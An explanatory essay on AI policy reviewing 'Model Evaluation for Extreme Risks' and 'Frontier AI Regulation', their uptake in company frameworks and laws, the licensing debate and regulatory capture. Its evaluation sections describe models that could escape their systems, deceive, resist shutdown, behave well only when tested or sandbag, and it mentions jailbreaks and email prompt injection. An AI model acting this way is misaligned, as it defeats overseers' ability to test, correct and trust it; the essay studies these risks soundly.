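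SocArXiv accepts work in law, which makes it a possible alternative to arXiv for policy papers. But in November 2025, shortly after arXiv's announcement, it stopped taking papers about AI models, theories about the future of AI, and several related topics. The pause lasted about three months. During that time, SocArXiv made exceptions for papers that a peer-reviewed journal had accepted, and it considered empirical studies of AI in society case by case. An author whom arXiv had turned away for lack of peer review would therefore have faced much the same requirement at SocArXiv. The server has since adopted an AI policy and narrowed its scope to the social sciences.

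Other repositories are easier to get into. The Stanford Digital Repository has invited Stanford authors affected by arXiv's rule to post there and get a DOI, a permanent identifier that other papers can cite. The independent researcher's letter is on Zenodo, a general-purpose repository. Cohen also mentions aiXiv, which accepts work written by language models, though a group trying to persuade a government may not want its proposal there. All of these can store a paper and make it citable, but they are less likely to reach machine learning researchers who look for new work on arXiv.

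## What "Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" proposed and what became of it

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes that developers test their most capable models for both the ability and the inclination to cause harm on a very large scale, and use the results to decide what happens to each model next. arXiv's new rule might keep the preprint out if it were submitted today. Thirteen of the paper's 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models the tests would cover. The others included Markus Anderljung and Shahar Avin, who had both worked on the 2020 coalition report.

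"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" defines extreme risks as those that could cause, for example, tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or a war between states. In 2023 developers already tested models for bias, toxic language and truthfulness, but very few tests covered risks on this scale.

### Ability and inclination

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would cause severe harm if misused or uncontrolled. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model would use its abilities to cause harm. A model can have a dangerous capability without being inclined to use it harmfully.

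Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities.

| Capability | What a model might be able to do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find flaws in a computer system, write code that exploits them and avoid detection |
| Deception | Tell believable lies and keep track of what it has to conceal |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs, or talk them into things they would not otherwise do |
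| Political strategy | Plan how somebody could gain influence among many competing actors |
| Weapons acquisition | Help people build a new weapon, such as a biological one, or get hold of existing ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Carry out a plan with many dependent steps and adapt it when something goes wrong |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or make existing ones better at dangerous tasks |
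| Situational awareness | Tell whether it is in training, under test or in use, and know facts about itself, such as which company made it |
| Self-proliferation | Escape the system it runs on, earn money, rent computers and run other AI systems on them |

"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" describes its list of dangerous capabilities as non-exhaustive, and the entries overlap. Long-horizon planning, for instance, is dangerous mostly because it makes the other capabilities more useful. According to the paper, the worst cases are likely to involve several capabilities at once. The model needn't have all of them, because a user, a hired worker or another AI system could supply the missing ones.

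"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" also offers a rule of thumb that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Releasing such a model would require very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence from alignment evaluations that it will behave as intended.

Capability tests are the easier kind to design, since testers can set a task and see whether the model succeeds. Google DeepMind, for example, was developing a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. But a model that fails a test might succeed with a better prompt or extra training, so testers have to try hard to bring the ability out.

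Alignment tests are harder because they are meant to show how a model would behave in situations nobody can list in advance. A model's answers may indicate that it doesn't object to being shut down, yet it may resist when it has a real chance to. Shevlane and colleagues suggest testing models in a wide range of settings, including honeypots (staged opportunities to misbehave), and studying their internal workings as well as their behaviour.

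### One model, from plan to release

Suppose a company wants to train Heron, an invented model that will write software. Under the scheme that "Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" proposes, Heron's history might go like this.

1. **Before training**, the company tests Heron's predecessor and some small experimental models. They find flaws in software but rarely manage to exploit them. The company forecasts that Heron will do better, writes a risk assessment, and decides to go ahead with tests at regular intervals.
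2. **Halfway through training**, Heron starts to write working attacks. The company pauses the run and looks for the cause. It could change the training data or settle for a smaller model. It should not simply train Heron to do well on the tests, which would hide the problem.
3. **The company tightens security.** It isolates Heron from other systems, restricts its network access and requires two people to authorise any change to the software around it.
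4. **After training**, the company's own staff, outside researchers and an independent auditor all test the finished model. Heron can still attack some systems, so they also check whether it would do so unprompted. They might leave a password within reach during an unrelated task, for example, and see whether Heron uses it.
5. **The company decides about release.** It could keep Heron back, or offer it to a few vetted security firms without the ability to run code. If nothing goes wrong, it gradually admits more users.
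6. **It reports the results** to regulators and other developers, but leaves out the details that would help an attacker.
7. **After release**, the company watches for new uses and tests Heron again before connecting it to new tools. It can restrict or withdraw the model at any time.

The scheme doesn't specify a test score at which Heron's developer would have to stop. Shevlane and colleagues write that "sufficiently concerning" results should delay or pause training, but they leave others to decide what is sufficient. The company also makes most of the decisions itself. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that an auditor or regulator might one day have to approve risky training runs, and they recommend that policymakers make outside audits compulsory. Anderljung and colleagues said much more about outside oversight two months later, when they discussed licensing and reporting duties.

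### What the paper shows and what it only proposes

Shevlane and colleagues report no experiment, and all five of their figures are diagrams rather than plots of data. One shows developers pushing the frontier outwards, towards models that could pose extreme risks, with a note that it is "purely illustrative". Another shows a company exposing its model to more of the world as evidence of safety accumulates. Both explain the proposal clearly, but a reader who skims may mistake them for evidence.

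"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" cites evidence for some of its premises. ARC Evals, a testing team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had already tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release, so such tests were feasible. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could make it much better at some tasks, so developers can miss what a model is able to do. But the proposal also depends on companies being willing to delay a valuable product because of a test result, and the paper contains no evidence that they would be.

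The table of capabilities is probably the most useful thing the paper took from the technical format, because it gave testers and officials a common set of names. However, the table is closer to a well-informed checklist than to a finding, since the paper doesn't report a method for choosing the nine entries. The paper also announces "five limitations" of model evaluation but lists six, a harmless error that a referee might have caught.

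### Who took it up

A citation or link in a later document shows that its writers knew of the paper. Shared wording makes this likely, though the wording in both may come from a third text. A later date shows only that the paper could have influenced the document.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, has the clearest connection to the paper. It links to Shevlane's *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (2023), the company's plain-language summary of the paper, and calls its own tests "early warning evaluations". Three of the paper's authors helped develop or lead the framework, and its acknowledgements name another five. This is good evidence of continuity, but much of it shows people bringing their own idea into their employer's policy. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) says the framework builds on the company's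 research on evaluating critical capabilities, which could refer to later work as well as to the 2023 paper.

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which includes tests for "dangerous capabilities" and a promise to pause training if a model's abilities outgrow the safeguards. The policy does not cite "Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks". Anthropic instead credits Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, and ARC Evals. Jack Clark of Anthropic was also a co-author. ARC Evals was testing models before the paper came out, so its work may well be the source of both documents.

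The case is weaker for OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023. Two OpenAI employees had signed the paper, and the subjects overlap, but OpenAI doesn't cite the paper. Companies also had another reason to write such policies that autumn, because the British government had asked them in September to publish their safety policies before its AI summit. Several did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

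The UK government released its own list of good practices, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), on the same day, and its wording is very close to the paper's. Shevlane and colleagues want to test "the propensity of models to apply their capabilities for harm". Officials recommend testing for "propensities to apply their capabilities" in ways that neither users nor developers want. They also recommend testing a model's predecessors before training it, then the model itself during training, before release and afterwards, as the paper does. These similarities are unlikely to be a coincidence. But the officials described their document as a guide to emerging practice and told readers not to treat it as government policy.

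Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Jade Leung, who co-wrote the paper while at OpenAI, joined the British effort in October 2023 and later became AISI's chief technology officer. AISI also tries to avoid one of the limitations the paper lists, that people may trust test results too much. It says that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe.

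The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, treats a model's capabilities and its propensities as separate sources of risk, much as Shevlane and colleagues had. Yoshua Bengio and Anderljung, who both co-wrote the paper, helped lead the groups that drafted the code. By then the vocabulary was common in the field, so the wording alone is weak evidence that the drafters took it from this paper.

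### What the companies added and left out

"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" called for tests at regular intervals during training but did not specify the intervals, which the companies later set themselves. Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in method) and also every three months. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase, and OpenAI after every increase of more than twofold.

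Anthropic's test for autonomy consists of tasks that would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours, such as building a simple worm that spreads to badly protected machines. A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggers stricter safeguards. OpenAI instead rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical. It would release a model only if every risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing one only if every risk was high or lower.

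All three companies planned to test whether their models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, or act and spread without human control. Only OpenAI gave persuasion its own category, and it moved that category out of its framework in 2025, as it explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. None of the three set a separate threshold for political strategy or situational awareness.

The institutions that first took up the scheme adopted its capability evaluations but little of its alignment evaluations. OpenAI asked for dependable evidence of alignment only once a model reached the critical level. Google DeepMind left misaligned AI to future versions of its framework. Anthropic expected to need an "affirmative case" that a model would not undermine its safety measures, but only at a level it had not yet defined. Britain's AI Safety Institute defined evaluations as assessments of a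 system's capabilities. Shevlane and colleagues had predicted that comprehensive alignment evaluations would be the hardest to build, and that difficulty probably explains much of the gap.

### How it has held up

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards for its third safety level, and in July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "high" for biological and chemical risk. Both companies described this as a precaution, since neither had established that its model had reached the threshold but neither could rule it out. "Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" lists hidden abilities among its limitations, but not the problem of what to do when test results near a threshold are unclear. Anthropic had come closer to this problem in its 2023 policy, where it conceded that testers could not truly put an upper bound on what a model can do.

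Test results have also proved less binding on company decisions than the 2023 documents suggested. Anthropic dropped its original promise to pause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version that took effect in April, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes a safety roadmap, risk reports, outside review and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Shevlane and colleagues worried about competition mainly because a company that saw a rival's test results might rush its own release. They did not list among their limitations that a company could change the rule that tied its decisions to its tests.

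"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" lists among its limitations the possibility that a model which knows its situation will deliberately behave well during an evaluation, and gives this as a reason to look inside models too. By 2025, developers were reporting that some models remarked during a test that they were probably being tested. Such a remark doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour, but it makes a good result on an alignment test harder to interpret. A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI made sandbagging a research category in its 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind had added deceptive alignment to its own framework that February, according to AGORA's summary of *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*.

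Shevlane and colleagues also listed harm outside the laboratory among the hazards of evaluation. A test could, for instance, distress the people a model talks to or, at worst, let the model spread. Their brief advice was that testers should establish safety protocols "where necessary".

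## What "Frontier AI Regulation" proposed in July 2023

Shevlane and colleagues left most decisions about a dangerous model to the company that built it. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, published on 6 July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues ask what governments should do, given that some companies may make bad decisions. They describe three problems with frontier models, propose three "building blocks" of regulation to address them, and suggest four safety standards that a regulator could enforce.

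### Why regulate development as well as use

The unexpected capabilities problem is that developers may not know what a model can do, even after testing it. The deployment safety problem is that safeguards on a released model often fail. For example, users "jailbreak" chatbots with prompts that get around their restrictions, and an attacker can hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read and follow. The proliferation problem is that far more people could misuse a dangerous model than could have built one, because running a model costs far less than training it. A model is also very hard to get back once somebody has published or stolen it.

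Anderljung and colleagues conclude that regulation should cover a model's development as well as its release and use. This is the most important step in the paper's argument. Many existing and proposed AI rules at the time applied to particular settings, such as law enforcement. Such rules are not enough, because regulators can't list the dangerous uses of an ability that nobody has noticed, and an industry regulator has no power over criminals.

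"Frontier AI Regulation" gives decent evidence that a model's abilities can go unnoticed, but much less evidence that the unnoticed abilities will be dangerous. A chart from Jason Wei and colleagues shows language models improving abruptly at certain tasks once they reach a certain scale. The examples in the text are harmless tasks: modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Readers have to infer that a dangerous ability, such as weapons design, could improve just as abruptly.

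Researchers also disagreed about whether new abilities appear abruptly. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo had argued in April 2023 that "emergent" abilities might be a "mirage" created by how researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has ten independent steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99 as models grow, the chance of getting all ten right, *p*^10, rises from about 0.001 to 0.35 to 0.90. Counting only perfect answers makes the ability seem to appear suddenly, even though scoring the individual steps would show steadier progress.

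Anderljung and colleagues reply in their second appendix that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, such as how often a self-driving car crashes. They add that forecasters rarely know beforehand which gradual measure will predict the result they care about. For example, a wrong answer in mathematics might count as nearly right because the number is close, or because the model made only one mistake, such as multiplying instead of dividing. These two ways of scoring would lead to different forecasts.

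This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the mirage argument makes dangerous abilities predictable. It is weaker evidence that the jumps are real, and the rebuttal it cites is by Wei, the lead author of the work the chart came from. But the case for regulating development probably doesn't depend on sudden jumps. Developers can overlook even an ability that grew smoothly, because nobody can test a general model on every possible task and users keep finding better prompts and tools after release, as they did with GPT-3.

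The evidence on proliferation is a table of five cases of varying quality. In one clear case of a developer losing control, people posted Meta's LLaMA model on public websites within about a week of Meta giving approved researchers access in February 2023. DeepMind had Gopher, which outperformed GPT-3 on many tests, about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, but DeepMind was a well-funded rival doing its own research. Stanford researchers spent less than 600 dollars trying to recreate ChatGPT, but according to a footnote, their method doesn't match the original's abilities. The table's caption describes the cases as "not necessarily typical".

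### What a regulator would do

"Frontier AI Regulation" proposes three building blocks: safety standards, visibility for regulators, and compliance. Governments would start by bringing together AI researchers, ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives to develop the standards. They would also let regulators see what developers are doing, through disclosure rules, audits and whistleblower protection. For compliance, Anderljung and colleagues describe increasingly strict options. Companies could certify themselves voluntarily, which they expect to be insufficient. An authority could publicly name companies that break the rules, fine them, or shut them out of the market. The strictest option is to require a licence to release a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one.

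A licence to release a model would resemble the approval a drug company needs before selling a medicine. Licences for development are rarer. "Frontier AI Regulation" defends them because thieves could steal a model before its release, and because companies often use models internally while still testing them. It cites two American precedents, special certificates for experimental aircraft and registration for people who hold certain dangerous pathogens. Before it starts training, an AI company might have to show that it can protect its model from theft and that it has assessed the risks.

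Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already asked Congress for an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* objected that licensing would not be enough by itself, especially if it covered only the most capable systems. Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious than Altman, and thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and might be excessive for the models of 2023. In a summary of the paper, Anderljung and two co-authors list as an open question whether a licensing regime would be "both warranted and feasible right now".

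"Frontier AI Regulation" is more specific about its four safety standards. It proposes that developers assess their models for dangerous capabilities and controllability, let outside experts examine the models, base release decisions on the assessed risk, and monitor new information afterwards.

"Frontier AI Regulation" illustrates its standard on release with four hypothetical models in biology. A chatbot that can answer school-level questions needs no extra restrictions. If an assistant can digest the scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights, the developer might release it with careful monitoring for perhaps 12 months. If an assistant can help design vaccines but could also, without safeguards, predict which pathogens would escape a vaccine, the developer should check who the users are and forbid some applications. If a model could design a pathogen capable of a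 pandemic on the scale of COVID and order its manufacture, the developer should not release the model and should consider deleting it.

For monitoring, the paper suggests that developers repeat a lighter risk assessment about every three months and be able to withdraw a model quickly. It supports several of these standards with a survey of 51 experts, in which 98% agreed at least somewhat that developers should assess risks before release. The survey shows that such standards were popular with people in the field, but provides little evidence about whether they would work.

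### What the authors did not agree on

Besides the general disclaimer under their names, Anderljung and colleagues note one specific disagreement among themselves, over whether to define frontier AI by its possible dangers or by how far it advances AI capabilities. A law might apply the second definition by covering models that use more training compute than those already released. A regulator could then tell which projects the rules covered without first judging how dangerous those projects were.

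"Frontier AI Regulation" describes its main definition as too imprecise for a law, and outsiders criticised it too. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the paper the main existing proposal for frontier AI regulation, but pointed out that a definition based on risk would eventually include models far behind the state of the art, which isn't what most people mean by "frontier". Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that putting a term like "dangerous capabilities" into practice is neither self-evident nor value-neutral, and is sometimes not technically feasible. It preferred incident reporting and government-supervised audits to a new super-regulator. A vague definition is most damaging to licensing, because a company has to know whether it needs a licence before it begins.

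### The argument over licensing

The best-known case against licensing came out on 10 June 2023, nearly four weeks before *Frontier AI Regulation*, so it isn't a reply to that paper. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, argued that malicious developers would ignore the requirement, so governments would have to monitor data centres, and more intrusively as training became cheaper. They noted that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a model that costs 100 million dollars to train would cost about 2.3 million seven years later. They concluded that licensing would gain "a few years" at most.

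"Frontier AI Regulation" also estimated that Falcon, one of the best open language models of the time, had cost less than a million dollars to train. That is true only if computing was cheap. Falcon used 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly 0.8 million dollars at the bottom of the price range the paper quotes and 2.3 million at the top. The paper's point holds at either price, since thousands of organisations could afford both.

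Anderljung and colleagues largely accept the premise. They suggest that a compute threshold could fall over time as algorithms improve, and they acknowledge that if millions of people could train dangerous models, governments should put more effort into regulating use and building defences. So they and their critics mostly disagree about how useful a delay would be. A few years might be valuable if society used them to prepare, for example by getting DNA synthesis companies to screen orders, but of little value otherwise.

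Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies, which is in tension with their claim that nobody could enforce it. The two claims could both be true, because licensing may deter small law-abiding companies but not criminals or foreign governments. But licensing would concentrate the industry less if more developers evaded it.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) is the most detailed reply to the paper itself. Jeremy Howard, a founding researcher at the research institute fast.ai, published it four days after the paper's first version. It began as a "red team" review, for which Anderljung and Jade Leung of OpenAI gave him drafts of the paper before release. Another co-author, Yonadav Shavit, helped him strengthen his criticisms.

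He argues, roughly, that a general-purpose model is like a computer, in that nobody can guarantee it will never do harm. A developer who has to guarantee safety can therefore offer the public only a restricted service, while its own staff keep the full model. If AI progress stalls, the rules will be unnecessary but tolerable. If AI becomes enormously powerful, the people with full access could become more powerful than any state, and everyone else would have strong reasons to steal the models or take over the companies. He concludes that the rules would do the most damage if AI becomes enormously powerful, which is the situation they are meant for.

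Howard would rather regulate high-risk uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and encourage open models so that many more people can look for threats and build defences. He contrasts the paper with the 2018 report on malicious use, whose recommendations he found much humbler. The lead author of that report had since moved to OpenAI.

One reasonable reply is that companies already keep their best models private without being legally required to, so licensing would add to the imbalance mainly by preventing open alternatives. Another is that publishing a model makes its safeguards easy to remove. In a follow-up article for Lawfare in January 2024, Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which researchers stripped the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. Both sides thought that open models did a lot of good, but "Frontier AI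 Regulation" suggests withholding potentially dangerous ones until their developers can show that release is safe.

The most important question is probably whether powerful models will help defenders more than attackers. Howard expects that they will if enough people have them, partly because of the record of open-source software. Anderljung and colleagues say they don't know. Experience with software may be a poor guide to biology, since engineers can often fix a program within days, but nobody can improve a population's immunity that quickly. Neither text has much evidence on the question.

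Howard also argues that the unpredictability of models' abilities doesn't justify regulating development, because a model can't cause harm until somebody uses it. This seems too hasty, because companies use their models before releasing them, and a thief would presumably use a stolen one. Harm can therefore occur while the company still regards the model as under development.

The analogy with medicines raises a further difficulty. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, study "approval regulation", in which a company must run certain experiments before it can get a licence. They argue that a simple version would suit frontier AI badly, partly because it is hard to define the regulated product and partly because the risks are deeply uncertain. Unlike a medicine, a model can gain abilities after approval when someone adds tools or trains it further. The unexpected capabilities problem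 is an argument against licensing as well as for it, because a licence based on tests doesn't guarantee much if those tests often miss what a model can do. Repeated assessments after release would help, but developers can't recall a model that people have already copied.

American law would probably allow licensing if Congress set it up carefully. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the First Amendment may protect some algorithms and outputs, but this doesn't rule out regulation. The government would also have to define clearly when developers acquire a legal interest in their models, because due process applies to such interests.

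### Harms the authors expected from their own regime

The section on limitations names four harms that the regime itself might do:

- Compliance costs could slow useful innovation. The authors tentatively believe that rules for a small set of models would avoid most of this, and might help smaller companies that build on them.
- Licences could concentrate power in the companies that hold them. The authors want governments to be able to act against abuses of market dominance, and to support wide access to low-risk AI.
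- Governments could abuse their power over AI development, particularly corrupt or authoritarian ones. The paper responds to this mostly with questions about where to place the authority and what checks it would need.
- Companies could capture the regulator, a worry that also applies to a paper with company co-authors.

Anderljung and colleagues also worry that developers might move to countries with looser rules, and that regulators might gradually widen the definition of dangerous capabilities.

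The remedies for concentration don't fully address Howard's objection. Anderljung and Korinek later proposed subsidies for smaller developers and the use of antitrust powers, which could limit a company's hold on the market but wouldn't give outsiders the full model. Jess Whittlestone, another co-author, conceded in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Paper launch* that people had "reasonably" criticised licensing as anti-competitive. She still thought some form of licensing would likely be necessary, together with competition rules. She also suggested keeping developers liable for some harms even after they met the licence's conditions, so that licensing wouldn't become a box-ticking exercise.

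### What became law

By late 2026 the European Union (AI Act), California (SB 53), New York (RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) had enacted laws that cover frontier models. None of these laws requires a licence to train or release such a model. The EU and California laws are in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Some people who opposed stricter rules support disclosure. The policy writer Dean Ball opposed SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but he supports SB 53. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argues that premature rules could lock in bad outcomes and that regulators should focus on companies rather than compute thresholds.

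The paper clearly influenced the debate, since CSET and Howard both took it as their main example. Its influence on the laws is harder to establish. The paper cites the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, which already had rules for foundation models before July 2023. Anderljung helped draft the EU's code of practice, but that is evidence of an author's influence, not the paper's. In the United States, the most visible trace of the paper is the word "frontier" in the full title of SB 53, though the word could have come through the many companies and governments that had adopted it by then.

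The table compares the paper's proposals with the three laws whose duties are easiest to set side by side.

| Proposal | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Influence of the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards written with many interested groups | Partly adopted, through a code of practice and later technical standards | Partly: large developers explain how they use existing standards | Much like California | Possible; in the EU, through Anderljung's role in the code |
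| Visibility for regulators | Adopted: developers notify the Commission of the largest models and report serious incidents | Adopted: incident reports to the state and protection for whistleblowers | Adopted: registration, and incident reports within 72 hours | Possible, but such duties are common in other industries |
| Risk assessment | Adopted for models with "systemic risk" | Adopted: large developers publish their methods and summaries of results | Much like California | Possible; *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* is an equally plausible source |
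| Outside scrutiny | Mostly through the code, which is voluntary | Partly: developers disclose how far they used outside assessors | Much like California | Possible |
| Release decisions based on risk | Partly: developers must reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can seek a model's withdrawal | Partly: large developers must follow the rules they publish | Much like California | Possible, though company safety policies are a closer model for the states |
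| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | Up to 1 million dollars per violation | Up to 1 million dollars, then 3 million for repeat violations | Possible, but fines are a standard tool |
| Licence for release or development | Not adopted | Not adopted | Not adopted | None |

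## Company co-authors and the charge of regulatory capture

On the title page of *Frontier AI Regulation* (version 4), eight of the 24 authors list an AI company as an affiliation. A ninth did the work as a contractor for OpenAI.

| Company | Authors |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage, and Gillian Hadfield, who lists the University of Toronto first |
| Google DeepMind | Joslyn Barnhart, Lewis Ho |
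| Microsoft | Eric Horvitz |
| Cohere For AI, the research arm of the company Cohere | Sara Hooker |
| OpenAI, as a contractor | Yonadav Shavit, who lists only Harvard |

*Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 authors, eight of whom worked for AI companies. That is a smaller share than in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, where 13 of the 21 did. But the company authors seem to have done more than their share of the work. Anderljung and colleagues credit three people with significant contributions that included writing and research, two of whom, Leung and O'Keefe, were at OpenAI. The total would be ten if it included the two authors who worked for Akin Gump, a law firm. The title page doesn't show whether the firm has AI companies as clients.

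Some of these companies would have been subject to any rules that resulted from the paper, so it is reasonable to ask whether their employees were helping to write rules that suited them.

### What would count as capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is steered away from the public interest and towards the interest of the regulated industry. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, two Harvard scholars who edited a book on the subject, define it more strictly. They require the steering to be consistent or repeated, and to happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). A preprint can't meet this definition alone because it isn't regulation, but at most it can help bring about captured regulation.

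People often infer capture from a match between a rule and what the industry wanted, which Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, consider weak evidence because the industry and the public sometimes want the same thing. In 1927, for example, every major interest group, including listeners, supported the American radio regulator's refusal to open more frequencies to broadcasters, according to Moss and Carpenter in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*. The usual explanation for the refusal is that existing stations wanted to keep competitors out, but Moss and Carpenter write that there is no evidence these stations applied improper pressure.

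A test that follows from their definition would go roughly like this:

1. Work out what the rule would have been if officials had served only the public. This is the hardest step, because people disagree about the public interest. Carpenter has suggested using the legislature's intent as a benchmark, as ProMarket reports.
2. Show that the actual rule is different, and that the difference favours the industry.
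3. Show that the industry wanted this difference and did something to get it.
4. Show that the rule changed because of what the industry did, and not for some other reason.

The European Union's treatment of open-source AI shows how much public documents can establish. Yew and Judge (2025) point out in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and that the final Act exempts much of it. This is good evidence for the third step. However, Jeremy Howard and other critics of licensing also wanted lawmakers to protect open models, and they may have been right that this serves the public. The first and fourth steps remain unresolved.

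Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call it "strong" if the public would be better off without the rule, and "weak" if the rule is worse than it should be but still worth having. Let *B* be the rule's benefits, *K* its costs, *C* the value lost to capture, and η the smallest net benefit that would justify having the rule. Capture is strong when

*B* − *K* − *C* < η.

Suppose η is zero and a rule has benefits of 10 and costs of 4. If capture destroys 3 units of value, the rule still yields a net benefit of 3, so the capture is weak and the sensible response is to repair the rule. If capture destroys 8, the rule does net harm, so the capture is strong and the government should fix, replace or abolish the rule. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

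Moss and Carpenter distinguish two kinds of regulatory capture. In the classic kind, large firms seek strict rules that keep competitors out. In "corrosive" capture, firms press for weaker rules or none, which Moss and Carpenter think is now probably much more common. Howard and other critics of licensing were mostly worried about the classic kind.

### How co-authorship could steer policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts about how AI companies influence American policy. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees included one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics or researchers, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four were in Europe. None worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose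 AI.

Each interviewee looked at a table of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most in AI policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academia in 10, control of information in nine, and the status of company experts in seven. The counts reflect what informed outsiders found plausible rather than how much any channel changed a law, and the prepared table may have prompted some answers.

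Several of these channels could operate through a co-authored preprint, most obviously agenda-setting. *Frontier AI Regulation* presents standards, disclosure and licences as options for regulating the most capable models. A legislator who starts with that paper may debate which of them to choose rather than whether they are the right options. One of the interviewees thought that companies' voluntary safety policies also set the agenda for regulation.

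The choice of problem also matters. Another interviewee complained that the attention given to text and image generation means uses such as surveillance and policing are ignored. Anderljung and colleagues focus on severe risks to public safety from very capable models, which leaves out most of what a trade union or a privacy group would worry about. They call the harms of current AI urgent and present their proposal as one part of a larger set of policies. But a paper with so many well-known authors draws a lot of attention to the part they chose.

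Companies may also supply the only technical account that officials have. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have better numbers than anyone else. This is less of a concern for *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose charts use other people's data, than for claims that only the company can check, such as how well its safeguards work or how much a test would delay a release.

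All of this can happen even if everyone is sincere. The same staffer thought that companies often support people who already agree with them rather than paying anyone to change their mind. An OpenAI employee may believe everything in a paper on licensing, and might have written it at a university too. The company would then exert influence by giving that person a salary, time to write and a well-known affiliation, which somebody who disagreed would not have.

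Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was captured. A majority worried about regulation being too weak or absent. Only three discussed using rules to hold back competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One argued that AI companies weren't looking for regulatory protection because their products weren't yet profitable, an argument that would no longer hold once they were. The other said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant compared with "billion-dollar training runs".

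Yew and Judge focus on the safety tests. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu between technology that avoids an existing law and technology that helps change what the law will be, and they put AI evaluations in the second group. They describe a cycle in which companies call their tests rigorous, so governments can rely on voluntary promises that depend on them, but also call the science of testing young, which makes it seem too early for binding law. Everyone then funds research to improve the tests, which makes the voluntary system look more scientific, and lawmakers continue to wait.

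This fits some of what the companies have written. OpenAI told American officials in 2023 that methods for evaluating risk were "nascent". Anthropic used the same idea in 2024 to argue against legislating too prescriptively and too early. Anderljung and colleagues also use the word, and warn that premature government action could make rules rigid. But they conclude that self-regulation probably won't be enough, which is the opposite of what Yew and Judge would expect from a company paper.

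The argument's weakness is that the science of testing really was young in 2023, however convenient it was to say so. Yew and Judge accept that the tests may work. They show that companies and governments could use the tests to delay legislation, but they don't trace any particular decision to delay to the tests.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, are much more alarmed than the experts of 2024. They searched news articles about major AI events for established patterns of corporate influence. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* puts the number of patterns at 27, and the abstract on the Social Science Research Council's site reports 249 instances. The most common patterns included attempts to shape public debate and the evasion or disputed interpretation of existing laws. The researchers want policymakers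 to treat the situation as an emergency. Their count is good evidence that companies try to influence policy in many ways, but an attempt that makes the news satisfies only the third step of the test above. The articles also came from times when company lobbying was most likely to attract reporters.

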